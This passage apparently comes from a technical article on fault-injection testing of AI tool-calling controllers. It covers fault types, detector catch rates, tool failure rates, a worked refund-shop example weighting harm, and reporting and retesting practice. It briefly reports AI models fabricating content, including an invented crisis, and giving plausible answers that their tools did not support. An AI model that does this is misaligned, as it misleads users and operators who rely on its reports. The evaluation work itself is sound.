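| Wrong design assumption | 4 | A program read model output by line position, so one missing line shifted every later field | 9 of 19 |
| Swallowed or diluted error | 5 | A used-up quota reached the operator only as "HTTP 502" | 16 of 29 |
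| Fabrication | 4 | The invented Hugging Face crisis | 3 of 10 |
| Missed step or blind spot | 8 | A new daily job never ran because nobody had scheduled it | 7 of 10 |

The detector flagged 46 percent of these faults, compared with 80 percent of ToolMaze's own silent faults in an earlier audit. It caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about a structured value, but only 6 of 27 hidden inside plausible text. Its notes didn't change the number of completed tasks, which stayed at 54 of 80 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 52 of 80 with V4 Pro. A detector tested only on faults its developers had in mind can therefore look much better than it is, and the same is probably true of a controller.

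Wu's counts shouldn't be used as fault rates. They come from one system, include only silent failures that somebody eventually found, and rest on a classification by Wu and an AI assistant, which nobody checked independently. But they suggest faults to test that most injectors omit, such as an error page delivered as ordinary content or an empty list that means "access denied".

### Failure rates of live tools

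Few measured error rates for tool calls are available. *RecSys Factory* (2026) describes a company's internal platform for building recommender systems, where 78.6 percent of 1,624 tool calls succeeded over 78 days. About 83 of the other calls correctly reported that something wasn't ready yet, which leaves an error rate of about 16 percent. Two developers made all the calls, which ranged from database queries to GPU training jobs, so this is a poor estimate of the error rate for product lookups in a shop.

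The failure rate of tool calls also depends on which model makes them. In *EmailBench* (2026), a benchmark of office email tasks, 0.3 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's calls failed, compared with 7.9 percent of GPT-5's. Much of this difference probably comes from bad calls. A team that estimates fault rates from its logs should leave out errors caused by the caller, or the estimate will be useless once the controller changes.

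The tester's own logs are usually the best source of example failures. Probing other people's services from outside doesn't help much. *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (2026) describes sending harmless test requests to 15 public endpoints, ten of which started properly and yielded 21 failures. To avoid damage, the researchers didn't exhaust quotas, trigger outages or try to change any data, so their sample contains no timeouts, rate limits or half-finished changes.

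### A decision for the keyboard shop

Suppose the shop wants a 4-billion-parameter controller to handle exchanges and refunds. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

The logs contain 50,000 calls, of which 600 (1.2 percent) returned an error that the caller hadn't caused. To estimate the silent faults, an employee compares 1,000 stored results with the database and finds that four are wrong (0.4 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.1 to 1.0 percent). Altogether, about 1.6 percent of calls are faulty. With seven calls per conversation, 11 percent of conversations contain at least one fault. In the worst hour on record, 8 percent of calls were faulty, enough to affect 44 percent of conversations. The shop tests at fault rates of both 1.6 and 8 percent per call.

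Before the first run, it writes down these limits:

| Measure | At 1.6 percent faulty calls | At 8 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a false refund promise | 5 per 1,000 | 20 per 1,000 |
| Duplicate charges after a lost reply | None in 1,000 forced cases | The same |
| Calls per task, in 95 percent of runs | At most 12 | At most 18 |

Setting limits in advance matters because a team that has just seen a large gain in completed tasks will be tempted to excuse a few more false promises.

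Even with no duplicates in 1,000 independent runs, the true rate could be as high as 0.3 percent. Because the injector forces a lost reply in every run, this is less alarming than the same rate in ordinary conversations. If only one charge in 1,000 loses its reply in service, 0.3 percent corresponds to about three duplicates per million charges.

At the logged fault rate, the shop expects 84 explicit faults and 28 silent ones in a thousand conversations, which contain 7,000 calls. Most test runs at that rate have no faults, so the shop also tests each type of fault separately, forcing one fault per run, and weights the results by how often each type appears in the logs.

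It then weights the failures by harm. An abandoned lookup counts as 1 because an employee has to take over. A false refund promise counts as 20 because the shop has to pay the difference or disappoint the customer. Here are the expected results per 1,000 conversations for three ways of running the same model:

| Set-up | Abandoned lookups | False refund promises | All failures | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
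| Plain controller | 34 | 14 | 48 | 314 |
| With recovery memory | 13 | 17 | 30 | 353 |
| With memory and a second price check by the harness | 13 | 3 | 16 | 73 |

The memory cuts failures by more than a third but increases harm, because the controller makes a few more false promises. This result depends on counting each false promise as 20 abandoned lookups. If it counted as fewer than 7, the memory would be an improvement even without the price check. Colleagues who can't agree on an exact weight may still agree that it is above 7.

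Only the set-up with the price check stays within the limit of five false promises. The shop can deploy it if it also meets the other limits. A low harm total alone wouldn't be enough, because many rescued lookups could offset dozens of false promises in that total.

The table counts only failures caused by faults, but 89 percent of conversations wouldn't contain a fault. In the MCP study, a model gave a plausible answer without support from its tools in 27 of 450 runs with faults, and in 21 of 450 runs where the injector passed every result through unchanged. The limit on false promises therefore has to cover runs without faults too.

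### What to report

Someone else should be able to repeat the test and recalculate the result. For that, the report needs:

- the exact model, its parameter count and numerical precision, the prompt, the tool schemas and the harness settings, including automatic retries
- the injector's code, the text of every fault, the seeds, and the planned and actual number of each fault
- clean and faulty pass rates for the same tasks, with the number of runs, intervals, and every excluded run
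- the source of the fault rates, the harm weights, and the limits with the date on which the team set them.

Failed attempts belong in the report as well. *Outcome Monitors* reports discarding its first incident-based test because only 58 percent of the injections had hit the intended tool. It also discloses that the rules for the second test were set after the first test's results had been seen, so readers can take that into account.

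The automatic grader should be checked against human grading. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites an analysis of four families of tool-calling benchmarks, including BFCL, in which automatic graders disagreed with humans 18.5 percent of the time. A report should therefore include how many runs a person graded by hand and how often that person disagreed with the automatic grader.

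### When to test again

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, further training or lower precision | The whole test |
| New prompt | The whole test, because recovery in Hu's experiments changed sharply with the prompt |
| New or changed tool schema | Clean and faulty runs of every task that can use the tool, after updating the injector |
| New harness, framework or inference engine | Clean and faulty runs, with the harness's recovery on and off |
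| Different fault rates, same types of fault | The weighting, plus new runs if the worst hour has become worse |

A harness update can change what the controller reads even if the model and prompt stay the same. Woo and colleagues list several ways frameworks handle a failed call. The OpenAI Agents SDK turns the error into a message through a function that developers can replace, LangChain offers add-ons for errors and retries, and Claude Code lets developers add context after the failure.

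Some faults will appear only after deployment. Wu's system had 4,286 automatic tests and 827 configuration checks, yet the owner found about 70 percent of the silent failures by reading what the assistant had sent. A review of the first 15 incidents found that the existing checks would not have fully caught any of them in advance, although checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 from recurring. Wu now sets aside half an hour a week to read the output. The keyboard shop could do the same with a random sample of conversations, comparing each promised refund with the amount paid.

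The shop should also occasionally trigger each alarm on purpose. In Wu's system, 67 of the checks had run no code for months but reported success every time.
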